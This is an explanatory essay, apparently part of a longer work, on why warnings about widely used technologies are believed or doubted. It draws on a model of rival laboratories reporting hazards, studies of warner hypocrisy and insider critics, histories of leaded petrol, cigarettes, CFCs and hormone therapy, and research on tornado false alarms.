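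Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose if a warning prompts a rival to speed up, so they withhold their findings more often than other laboratories do. The rival takes this into account when it interprets a warning. In an illustration using Ding's formulas, 60 per cent of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the warner has at least a 50 per cent chance of being advanced. If every laboratory published its findings, the rival would always speed up after a warning. In equilibrium, enough advanced laboratories keep quiet that a warner has exactly a 50 per cent chance of being advanced, and the rival speeds up after only some warnings.

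Paying laboratories to report hazards has a mixed effect here. If the value of reporting rises from 2 to 3 in this illustration, the share of findings that laboratories publish rises from 12 to 18 per cent, but the rival's chance of speeding up after each warning rises from 50 to 75 per cent. Warnings followed by a speed-up therefore become more than twice as common. A published warning still implies a 50 per cent chance that the warner is advanced, so an observer who studied only the warnings would not notice the change.

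Ding's model also gives a reason to trust some warners who have something to gain. Suppose a laboratory gains from warning only because others will then take precautions against an accident that would also hurt it. It will not warn if it expects the rival's extra haste to add more danger than the precautions remove, so its decision to warn implies that warning reduces the risk of an accident. This inference fails if somebody else pays the laboratory for warnings, because it may be warning for the money. Ding finds that a subsidy can still reduce accidents, up to a limit, if the laboratory would otherwise bear too little of the harm.

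Outsiders cannot easily see what a warner stands to lose. When Anthropic warned in April 2026 that an unreleased model could find serious software vulnerabilities, the head of its competitor OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding cites this remark as one natural reading of such a warning.

### Advisers who do not follow their own advice

People also judge warners by their own conduct. Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber studied this in *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016). In online surveys, Americans read about a climate researcher who advised an audience to use less energy, and then learned how much energy the researcher used. On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, a researcher with low home energy use scored 0.55 on average, and one with high use scored 0.00. The effect was similar for male and female researchers.

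*Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) repeated the test with 3,646 people and got averages of 0.51 and 0.07. This time the researcher also recommended one of six public policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When the researcher used a lot of energy at home, support for five of the six policies fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. For renewable energy, the most popular policy, the drop was only 0.07 points and could have been chance.

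The effect on credibility is partly built into the measure, because one of the scale's six statements is that the researcher's behaviour is consistent with the advice. Participants would reject that statement if the behaviour was plainly inconsistent. A drop of two points out of five on it would lower the overall score by 0.17, more than a third of the gap in the later study. The effect on policy support does not have this problem, and it is much smaller. Attari and colleagues also treated belief in climate change as an opinion that participants already held, so their results concern trust in the warner and readiness to act, and do not show that a hypocritical adviser makes people doubt the hazard.

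Hypocrisy can be evidence of what someone believes. A scientist who claims that a household product is deadly but keeps it in the kitchen probably does not mean it. This evidence becomes weaker as a society comes to depend on a technology. In the worked example of lock-in, a newcomer who was certain of the hazard still chose the riskier technology because everyone else used it. An early warner can decline to buy a product that hardly anyone owns, but a late warner about cars or smartphones will probably own one, and will look inconsistent to anyone who judges sincerity by conduct.

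People seem to make some allowance for warners who can't avoid using the technology they warn about. Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* reports that participants were more sensitive to a researcher's energy use at home than to their flying, although flying contributes far more to their carbon footprint. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people may excuse flying because they see it as part of the job. If so, someone who warns after lock-in should explain which of their uses of the technology are unavoidable and give up the others.

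Warners can also regain credibility. In a further study with 1,772 people, researchers who used to fly a lot or waste energy at home, but had since cut back, were about as credible as those with low footprints. Partial reform worked about as well as complete reform. Participants judged the researchers by their current behavior, which is encouraging for late warners who once helped to promote the technology. Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016) quotes Attari as saying that climate researchers, including the three who did the study, should make strong efforts to reduce their own footprints.

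### When a warning makes the seller look honest

A seller who warns customers about its own product speaks against its own interest, which can earn it trust. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) argues that this explains why warnings in advertisements sometimes increase later sales. An advertisement that mentions drawbacks seems fairer and better informed than one that lists only benefits. The paper suggests that over time people think less about the side effects and more about their impression that the advertisement was honest.

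Among the 71 smokers in the cigarette experiment, a warning cut average orders from 3.00 packs to 0.75 for delivery within a day, but raised them from 0.87 to 5.16 for delivery in three months.

In an experiment on the role of trust, 76 men saw an advertisement for a hair-loss medicine, with or without a warning that it commonly caused weight gain. Men who rated the advertisement straight away found it equally trustworthy with or without the warning, at about 3.6 on a seven-point scale. Two weeks later, the trustworthiness rating was 4.88 among men who had seen the warning and 3.35 among those who hadn't. The warning made the medicine less attractive at first and more attractive two weeks later.

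These results need a larger replication. Each group had fewer than about 20 people, the number of cigarette packs people ordered varied enormously, and several of the differences only just reached statistical significance. The finding is also surprising. When Steinhart and colleagues showed the cigarette advertisement to 23 marketing professors, the professors thought opinions of the product were more likely to worsen over time than improve.

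Steinhart and colleagues also wanted to know whether people trust a voluntary warning more than one required by law. Their pilot studies failed because most participants did not believe that a seller had given the warning voluntarily. Those participants had evidently learned to expect sellers to warn only when the law requires it. A firm that does warn voluntarily may therefore get little credit unless it can show that nobody forced it to.

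If the effect is real, a seller can profit from warning about its own product, provided that customers buy later. This makes it harder to distinguish warners who lose by a warning from those who gain. A warning may also make customers trust the company more without making them readier to act on it, and they may buy more of the product.

### A motive does not make a warning false

A warning is true or false whatever the warner hopes to gain. A motive can reduce the weight of a warning to almost nothing, but it is not a reason to think the hazard less likely than before the warning was given. In the worked example, the warning from someone who profits from alarm still raised belief in the hazard from 10 to 14 per cent. A listener who becomes more confident that a product is safe because a competitor attacked it is mistaken, unless competitors attack safe products more often than dangerous ones.

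Motives also matter less when the warner provides evidence that others can test. If a disinterested laboratory repeats the competitor's experiment, and its test is as reliable as the disinterested warner in the example, a positive result raises belief from 14 to 57 per cent, which is more than the disinterested warner achieved alone. In the keyboard dispute, August Dvorak's patent was a good reason to check the Navy study, but the flaw in how the Navy team measured typing speeds is what damaged it.

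People who care about a subject may be less influenced by who is speaking. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had participants read a message with either six arguments or two, from a likable or an unlikable person. Those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Those who did not expect to discuss it were swayed by likability instead. Being likable is different from being disinterested, but the result suggests that users with a serious stake in a technology would give evidence more weight than gossip about the warner.

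Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978) found in *The persuasive effects of source credibility* that a highly credible source could help persuasion, hinder it or make no difference, and that the listener's initial opinion was important. Choosing a spokesperson with no financial interest is sensible, but it will not make up for a weak case.

### Insiders who repent late

People give more weight to a warning that goes against the warner's own interest. This gives former insiders an advantage, which Maria Farrell, a writer on technology and digital rights, argues they often do not deserve. Her essay "The Prodigal Techbro" (The Conversationalist, 2020) compares technology executives who turn against their old employers with the prodigal son of the New Testament. The son comes home starving, ready to work as one of his father's servants. Farrell argues that the executives skip this stage and go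 straight from a well-paid job to newspaper columns, book deals and TED talks. One of her examples is Ross Lajeunesse, who joined Google in 2008, left in 2019 and wrote that the company had changed. Farrell thinks Google was the same company and had begun to treat some insiders as it already treated outsiders.

If Farrell is right about the rewards, listeners may be giving these insiders too much credit. An insider who gives up a career to warn the public loses by it, but one who moves into a second successful career as a professional critic may gain more from alarm than an ordinary researcher does. Insiders still deserve attention because they may know facts that outsiders cannot get. A former employee adds evidence by revealing an internal test result, but repeating what activists have said for ten years mainly adds a famous name to their claims.

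Farrell also describes a moral hazard, in which protection from the consequences of a choice encourages people to make it. A manager who discovers a danger could earn another million dollars by staying for five more years and be just as welcome as a critic afterwards, which gives the manager a reason to wait. Meanwhile, the activists who spoke at the start and never took the money get less attention and funding. Punishing late insiders would remove the reward for waiting, but it would also leave those who have already waited with no reason to speak. Farrell accepts that everyone needs second chances and does not ask for such punishment. She wants late converts to admit the harm, read the earlier research and pass some of their invitations to the people who did it.

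Her follow-up, *Story ate the world. I'm biting back* (2020), makes the same complaint about *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary on the harms of social media that features former technology executives. She argues that the film crowds out people who suffered from the technology or wrecked their careers by criticising it, and that insiders tend to favour mild remedies. Insiders may have good reasons for this, and a moderate proposal may frighten users of a locked-in technology less. But listeners who hear only that proposal cannot judge whether it is enough.

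Crowding out earlier critics also strengthens the argument from silence. If the public first hears of a danger from an executive who left last year, it may conclude that nobody had noticed it before and wonder why. An insider who starts by naming the people who gave the same warning ten years earlier shares some of the attention with them and shows that the warning is not new.

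## Four late warnings: leaded petrol, cigarettes, CFCs and hormone therapy

People usually have several reasons to doubt a late warning. A technology that millions of people use has a long safe record, is expensive to replace, and has often gone years without a well-known warning, and many people have money at stake in it. The histories of leaded petrol, cigarettes, CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) and hormone therapy for menopause give some idea of how much each of these reasons matters. Manufacturers resisted the first three warnings for years. Doctors and patients acted on the hormone warning within months, and many doctors have since concluded that it covered too many women.

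### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop its new engines from knocking, which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a small dose of tetraethyl lead prevented this. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the company's name and sales literature. In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would build up on busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about it, Midgley replied that it had no experimental data but was confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, tells this story in the European Environment Agency's collection of case studies, *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013).

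In October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within about a week, and 35 others showed severe signs of lead poisoning. The first to die had suffered hallucinations and paranoia. The Surgeon General called a conference for 24 May 1925. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio Department of Health argued there that leaded petrol had been on public sale for 27 months, which should have been long enough for some poisonings to come to light, and none had. Few people knew that the Ethyl Corporation paid him as a consultant. In a private letter a week earlier, he had agreed in principle with a colleague who wanted to stop public use, but feared that such caution would hold back progress.

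Hayhurst was using the lack of harm so far to rule out a danger that takes years to appear. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, told the same meeting that lead poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation".

A committee of scientists then spent seven months examining 252 drivers, filling-station attendants and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. The study was too small and too short to find much. If leaded petrol had made one exposed person in 1,000 ill each year, the committee would have had about a 14 per cent chance of seeing even one case. At that rate, ten million exposed people would have suffered 10,000 cases a year. The committee admitted that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and asked for continued research, which the Public Health Service never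 did. For the next forty years, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for all the studies of the additive.

The warnings of the 1920s came when leaded petrol had only just gone on sale, so lock-in cannot explain why they failed. Kovarik writes in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline* that executives protected their profits by falsely claiming there was no alternative. In 1921 Midgley himself had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a 30 per cent alcohol blend and praised the fuel. He thought alcohol would cost two dollars a gallon to make from farm waste, which was a real drawback, but the conference, which lasted less than seven hours, never compared that cost with the risk of lead.

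Lock-in came soon afterwards. By 1937 at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained the additive, and only one major brand did without it. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe. The later lack of complaints was partly a result of this order, which made it weaker evidence that leaded petrol was safe.

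### Kehoe's demand for proof

The lead industry's most prominent scientist was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose Cincinnati laboratory was founded with money from Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, writes that Kehoe drew a strict distinction between conjecture about harm and hard facts, and that this led to voluntary self-regulation by the industry. In practice, leaded petrol could stay on sale until critics proved that it was harming the public.

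That can be a reasonable rule for a product that anybody is free and able to study, but it works badly when the manufacturer pays for all the research. Suppose an additive is harmful, and independent researchers would have a 10 per cent chance of proving it each year, while the manufacturer's researchers would have a 1 per cent chance. Over forty years, the independent researchers would almost certainly find the proof, but the manufacturer's researchers would have only a one in three chance.

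Kehoe's evidence came from comparing groups that had all absorbed lead. He first compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant, and found lead in both groups. When critics objected, he went to a remote farming village outside Mexico City and found lead in the villagers too. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and, at those levels, harmless.

Clair Patterson, the California Institute of Technology geochemist who had worked out the age of the Earth, noticed that Kehoe had mistaken lead pollution for a natural level of lead, because he had spent years trying to keep stray lead out of his own samples. In 1965 he argued that the levels doctors called normal were typical but not natural. According to Caltech, he estimated that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. Needleman and Gee report that he and his colleagues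 found about 600 times as much.

Kehoe reviewed Patterson's paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson had no money at stake, so Kehoe attacked his competence, calling him woefully ignorant of biology, and suggested he might be a passionate supporter of a cause. After Patterson refused research money from the Ethyl Corporation, the Public Health Service did not renew his contract and the American Petroleum Institute ended another. At a Senate hearing in 1966, Kehoe still maintained there was no evidence of a danger to the public. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) treats Kehoe as representing the industrial view of lead and Patterson the public health view.

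### What the catalytic converter changed

In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit its new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, to comply with the Clean Air Act. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so the company that had introduced leaded petrol now needed unleaded petrol. It had sold its stake in Ethyl in 1962. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in all petrol to protect health. An industry advertisement claimed that removing the lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Ethyl and DuPont sued, but an appeal court upheld the rule in 1976.

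The best-known study of harm to children came in 1979, when Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the European chapter, reported on the lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and associated higher levels with a loss of about five IQ points. The industry called the loss small. On the usual IQ scale, a five-point drop in the average raises the share of children scoring below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 per cent and cuts the share above 130 from 2.3 to 1 per cent. No parent could have noticed such a loss in one child, so families could have used leaded petrol for generations without learning of the harm. The industry attacked Needleman, so his history of the affair is partisan, but its dates and decisions are easy to check.

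Between 1976 and 1980 the amount of lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 per cent. The United States completed the phase-out in 1995, seventy years after the conference. Germany cut its limit to 0.15 grams a litre in 1976. Britain, which had Europe's largest plant making the additive, decided on the same limit only in 1981. It backed lead-free petrol in 1983, after a well-funded public campaign. Germany supported lead-free petrol because catalytic converters would help to save its forests, and European law required the fuel from 1989.

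Drivers did not have to believe Patterson to switch to unleaded petrol. Many bought it because their new cars needed it. Pollsters did not track opinion about leaded petrol as they did about smoking, so nobody can say how much belief in the hazard changed. The catalytic converter clearly changed how much it cost manufacturers to act.

### Cigarettes

Doctors had suspected since the 1920s that cigarettes caused lung cancer. Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, describes a 1921 report from the University of Minnesota that the share of autopsies finding death from lung cancer had risen about sevenfold after 1918. Much better evidence came in 1950, when Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States and Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain compared lung-cancer patients with other patients and found that far more of the cancer patients were heavy smokers. The warning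 came late, as smoking was already common. In 1954, 47 per cent of American adults smoked, according to *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion*.

In January 1954 the American tobacco companies answered with a full-page statement in hundreds of newspapers. They said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, that the authorities disagreed about its causes, and that the companies would pay for research. Six manufacturers set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which, according to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*, offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product."

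Scientists with respectable posts were more convincing than a denial from the tobacco companies, and the promise of further research made it seem sensible to wait. Kehoe had also asked for more proof, but he controlled almost all the research on lead. The tobacco companies had to pay for a counterargument because independent researchers kept publishing.

*North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) brings together decades of polls. The table lists some of them beside smoking rates from Blizzard's *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, a history based on Gallup polls.

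| Date of poll | Americans who thought smoking a cause of lung cancer | Americans who had smoked in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | 39% | 40–45% |
| June 1962 | 47% | 40–45% |
| March 1964 | 62% | 40–45% |
| April 1972 | 71% | 43% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 28% (1989) |

Many Americans had heard the warning about smoking but did not believe it. In June 1954, 90 per cent knew of reports that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39 per cent thought it did. Belief reached 50 per cent in the summer of 1957, after the American Cancer Society issued a report, but stood at 47 per cent in 1962. About a quarter of Americans had no opinion throughout these years, which suited the companies. Belief stopped rising while the evidence kept growing, though the polls cannot show that the campaign of doubt was the cause.

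Belief rose from 53 to 62 per cent between July 1963 and March 1964. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General had published an advisory committee's report, which concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Most of its evidence was already public, but the committee was new and its members were unusually hard to accuse of bias. The Surgeon General had excluded anyone who had taken a public position on smoking, and had let the tobacco industry, among others, strike names from the list of candidates. That is a plausible reason why the report persuaded people whom the original studies had not, though heavy news coverage must have helped too.

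Most American adults thought smoking was harmful despite years of apparently safe smoking. In Gallup polls, 60 per cent said so in 1949, before the main studies came out, and 70 per cent in January 1954. Far fewer accepted the link with lung cancer. Smokers could notice a cough or shortness of breath themselves, but they had to trust others about a cancer that appeared only after decades.

From 1954 to 1972 belief in the link rose by more than 30 points, while the share of Americans who smoked hardly changed, though new smokers may have replaced those who quit. Smoking began its long decline only after 1972, the year after cigarette advertisements ended on American television and radio, and continued to fall as states and employers restricted where people could smoke. Blizzard suggests that these restrictions may have reduced smoking more than education did. People were much more willing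 to support rules than to stop smoking. In January 1965, 62 per cent of Americans favoured warning labels on cigarettes, according to the Marist Poll, and Congress required them that year, 15 years after the studies of 1950.

### CFCs

Thomas Midgley also invented CFCs, in 1928. They do not burn and are not poisonous, so they quickly replaced dangerous refrigerants such as ammonia. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners and foam. By 1974, after more than forty years without any sign of harm, the world was making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main kinds.

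In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained why that record proved nothing. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules, because the reactions don't use it up. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Nobody had warned earlier because nobody had worked out the chemistry, and nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone.

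The response depended on how CFCs were used. In sprays, they had cheap substitutes, such as other propellants, pumps and roll-on deodorants. Many American consumers switched, the household-products company S.C. Johnson gave up CFCs in 1975, and the US government banned them in most sprays in 1978. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no ready substitute and continued to use CFCs. By the mid-1980s, world production was rising again.

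The public's responses to CFCs in spray cans and in refrigerators come close to an experiment on how the difficulty of switching affects action. The warners, the evidence and the public were the same, but spray cans were easier to replace. Motivated disbelief is a poor explanation for the difference, since a household would have had to believe the warning about spray cans and doubt it about refrigerators. People were ready to act where it was easy. Households could also give up spray cans on their own, whereas only manufacturers could redesign refrigerators.

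DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements in 1975 to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. It then spent years arguing that the evidence was not good enough, and around 1980, as further regulation became less likely, it cut back its search for substitutes. In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. In 1986 DuPont said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole when 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which committed them to halving CFC consumption by the end of the century.

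Substitutes and scientific evidence both seem to have moved DuPont to phase out CFCs. An international agreement would bind its competitors, and a company ahead on replacements could profit from one. But early in March 1988 DuPont refused a request from three US senators to honour its promise, and less than three weeks later it announced the phase-out. No new substitute had appeared in the meantime, but a large scientific panel had reported that ozone was also thinning over the Northern Hemisphere. The UN has estimated that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts (cited in presentation slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, CHE 2013).

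### Hormone therapy

Doctors prescribe estrogen, often with the hormone progestin, to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause. In the 1990s many women also took it because they believed it would prevent heart disease. *National use of postmenopausal hormone therapy* (2004) reports that American prescriptions rose from 58 million in 1995 to 90 million in 1999, enough for about 15 million women.

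The Women's Health Initiative, a publicly funded research programme, tested the most common combined pill in a randomised trial, giving 8,506 women the pill and 8,102 a placebo. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports that the researchers stopped the trial after an average of 5.2 years, instead of the planned 8.5. For every 10,000 women taking the pill for a year, there were 7 more cases of heart disease, 8 more strokes, 8 more clots in the lungs and 8 more breast cancers, but 6 fewer bowel cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. On the trial's overall measure, which counted these illnesses and deaths together, the pill caused 19 extra events per 10,000 women a year. A doctor with 100 patients on the pill would have seen about one extra event every five years, too few to notice.

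Prescriptions began to fall as soon as the results came out in July 2002. In the first half of 2003, they were down 66 per cent for Prempro, the combined pill in the trial, and 33 per cent for Premarin, which contains only estrogen. Long-standing users stopped too, unlike most of the montelukast patients. *Sources of information influencing the state-of-the-science gap* (Chew and Wu, 2017) brings together surveys in which 32 to 63 per cent of women gave up the treatment.

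The women's safe experience and the manufacturer's interests both worked against the warning. Between 1998 and 2005 Wyeth, which made both pills, arranged for more than 50 medical articles that stressed the benefits and recruited prominent experts to appear as their authors. The warning overcame this partly because the trial randomly assigned women to the pill or the placebo, so nobody could argue that hormone users had been less healthy to begin with, and because its sponsors had nothing to sell. The trial also contradicted the main reason many healthy women had for taking the pill, and women without symptoms could stop without needing a substitute.

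News coverage probably mattered more than detailed knowledge. Six newspapers published 11 reports a month on hormone therapy before the trial's results and 197 a month around their release, and women in areas with more negative coverage were more likely to stop taking it. Yet only 29 per cent of women in one 2004 survey knew of the trial's findings. Wyeth and its competitors also promoted hormone therapy less. *Promotion and prescribing of hormone therapy after report of harm* (2004) found that spending on promotion fell by 37 per cent and prescriptions by 32 per cent within nine months, and suggests that the first may have contributed to the second.

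### A warning that covered too many women

The hazard was real, but the warning reached many women to whom the results did not clearly apply. *The Controversial History of Hormone Replacement Therapy* notes that the women in the trial were 63 years old on average, that many were more than ten years past menopause, and that they took only one combination of hormones. In 2003 the FDA put a boxed warning about heart disease, stroke and other risks on all estrogen products, including low-dose creams. According to the FDA, about 2 million women aged 46 to 65 received a prescription in 2020, when there were about 41 million American women aged 45 to 64. Some of the others must have put up with severe symptoms because they feared a risk that was small at their age.

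*The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (Perrone, 2025) reports that on 10 November 2025 the FDA announced it would remove the statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warning, but keep the warning that estrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. A new analysis of the trial had found no increase in heart problems among women in their fifties, but an increase among women in their seventies. JoAnn Manson of Harvard, one of the scientists behind the original research, welcomed the change because a single warning for everyone had frightened off women who might benefit.

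The correction had weaknesses of its own and deserves as much scepticism as the original warning. Instead of convening its standing advisers, the FDA invited a dozen experts, most of whom favoured hormone therapy and many of whom consulted for drug companies or prescribed the drugs. In its announcement, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) blamed the boxed warning for the collapse in use, although prescriptions had started falling the year before the FDA imposed it. HHS also described the trial's main finding as a statistically non-significant rise in breast cancer, omitting a 41 per cent rise in strokes and a doubling of clots in the lungs.

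Doctors had begun to change their minds before the FDA did. Sarnak (2026) reports in *Dana Sarnak, PhD, and Wen Shen, MD, on trends in menopause hormone therapy* that prescribing at Johns Hopkins hospitals and clinics stayed between 18 and 28 orders per 1,000 patients until the end of 2024, rose to 50 during 2025 and reached 61 in early 2026. By September 2026 demand was high enough that doctors and lawmakers were asking the FDA to recognise a shortage of estrogen patches, according to CBS News' *Estrogen patch shortage prompts doctors, lawmakers to seek FDA action*. Even so, the warning label, which people had believed at once, had stayed in place for 22 years.

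### Comparing the four cases

The table measures the time from the late warning to action in each case, so for leaded petrol it starts with Patterson's warning in 1965 and leaves out those of the 1920s.

| | Leaded petrol (1965) | Cigarettes (1950) | CFCs (1974) | Hormone therapy (2002) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe experience | Experts used it to dismiss the danger | Most people thought smoking harmful anyway | Four decades without known harm | Many long-standing users stopped anyway |
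| Dependence on the technology | High until cars needed unleaded petrol | High; belief rose but smoking did not fall | High for refrigerators, low for sprays | Low for women without symptoms |
| Earlier silence | Industry controlled the research | Doctors had raised it since the 1920s | Nobody knew the chemistry | Earlier studies had suggested a breast cancer risk |
| Independent warner | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
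| Visible harm | No | Yes, after decades | Only from 1985 | No |
| Evidence at the time | Measurements of lead | Comparisons of patients | Chemical theory | Large randomised trial |
| Substitute | Unleaded petrol | Nothing as satisfying | Cheap for sprays, late for refrigerators | Many could simply stop |
| Time to action | 8 years to a US rule, 30 to the end of sales | 15 years to US labels, 22 to a lasting fall in smoking | 4 years for US sprays, 13 to a treaty | Prescriptions down by a third in 9 months |

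The fastest responses were to the warnings about hormones and CFC sprays, and in both cases acting was easy. The hormone warning came from a large randomised trial, while the warning about sprays rested on a chemical theory. Neither response required visible harm. The trial probably helps to explain why so many women believed the warning about hormones, but no one could have run one on cigarettes, petrol or the ozone layer. These comparisons support the idea that lock-in makes people less ready to act. They give much less support to the idea that dependence makes people disbelieve warnings, since belief in the dangers of smoking rose for decades while many people went on smoking.

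None of the warners sold a rival product, so these cases can't show how people treat a warner with a financial interest. There is also little sign that the public held earlier silence against the warners. Kehoe came closest to doing so when he defended leaded petrol by citing decades of research that had found no danger, almost all of it funded by the industry.

Four cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. They are also famous, mostly American, and concern hazards that turned out to be real for at least some people. A doubted warning that proved wrong would rarely become a well-known history. The European Environment Agency's collections have a similar bias, because the agency looked mainly for hazards that governments had recognised too late. The 2001 volume covers asbestos and CFCs, among others, and the 2013 volume adds leaded petrol. The agency gave chapter authors the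 same seven questions and had other experts review the chapters, which makes the individual histories more reliable. The second volume also includes a chapter on false positives, but the collections are still not a fair sample of warnings.

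## False alarms and the credibility of early warnings

Lock-in gives people who know of a hazard a reason to speak early, while the technology is still easy to change. The main objection is that early evidence is thin, so more early warnings turn out to be wrong, and people who have heard a few false alarms may ignore a correct warning later. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable.

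### How often an early warner will be wrong

Suppose 10 of every 100 new technologies hide a serious hazard. An early test gives an alarming result for 80 per cent of the hazardous ones and 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A scientist who warns after every alarming result will be right 8 times and wrong 18 times. A better test, which requires ten years of use, gives an alarming result for 90 per cent of the hazardous technologies and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. A scientist who waits for it will be right 9 times and wrong about twice.

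False warnings reduce trust in the warner even among people who reason well. For example, a listener might think a warner is equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful warners raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where a hazard is real and 10 per cent where it is not, while careless ones do so in 90 and 60 per cent. The first warning raises the listener's belief in a hazard from 10 to 21 per cent. If it proves false, the chance that the warner is careful falls from 50 to 14 per cent, and their next warning, about a different hazard, raises belief from 10 to only 16 per cent. Listeners who lump all early warners together will also lose trust in people who have never given a false warning.

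But acting on an early warning requires little sacrifice. Of the scientist's 26 early warnings, 31 per cent were right. In the worked example of lock-in, with a possible harm of 80, a 31 per cent chance that the warning is right is enough for the first newcomers to choose the safer technology, but not for anyone who arrives once the riskier one has 40 users. Early warnings from someone who is usually wrong can therefore be well worth heeding, but only if people keep listening. Weather forecasting is a good test of whether people do, because forecasters warn often and soon find out if they were right.

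### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the rate was higher, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. Longer notice of a tornado prevented about as many casualties as false alarms caused, so forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

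Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, so their figures do not show whether anyone ignored a warning. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues surveyed people within a month of severe weather in their area and asked what they had done. For every extra 10 percentage points in a county's false-alarm rate, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were about 18 per cent lower. Yet most residents thought false alarms were rare. Most areas had rates above 50 per cent, but 65 per cent of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. If false alarms did make people less ready to act, they did so without making them think the forecasters were unreliable.

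Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States about tornado warnings and found no cry-wolf effect. The actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who follow warnings closely notice more false alarms. After a false alarm, people mainly felt relieved and grateful. Fifty-eight per cent said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, though 44 per cent said they would be more critical of them.

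Trainor and colleagues' survey was poorly suited to detecting a cry-wolf effect. The average false-alarm rate in the respondents' counties was about 87 per cent, and in 30 per cent of cases every warning had been false, so few people had reliable warnings to compare with. The region had also been reminded of the danger in April 2011, when tornadoes killed 252 people in Alabama. A meteorologist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* had no doubt that false alarms in Birmingham contributed to the deaths that year. The casualty figures and the survey make a modest cry-wolf effect likely, and many people still take shelter after years of mostly false warnings.

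### Trust in bad advice

In an experiment, researchers can vary the false-alarm rate and keep everything else the same. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road-maintenance company over 60 winter nights, 18 of which had frost. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salting the roads or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer aid advised them, recommending salt at different probabilities of frost for different groups. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the detailed results for 354 students.

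| Aid recommends salt if the chance of frost is at least | Nights it recommended salt | False alarms | Frosts missed | Cost of always following it | Students' trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.76 |

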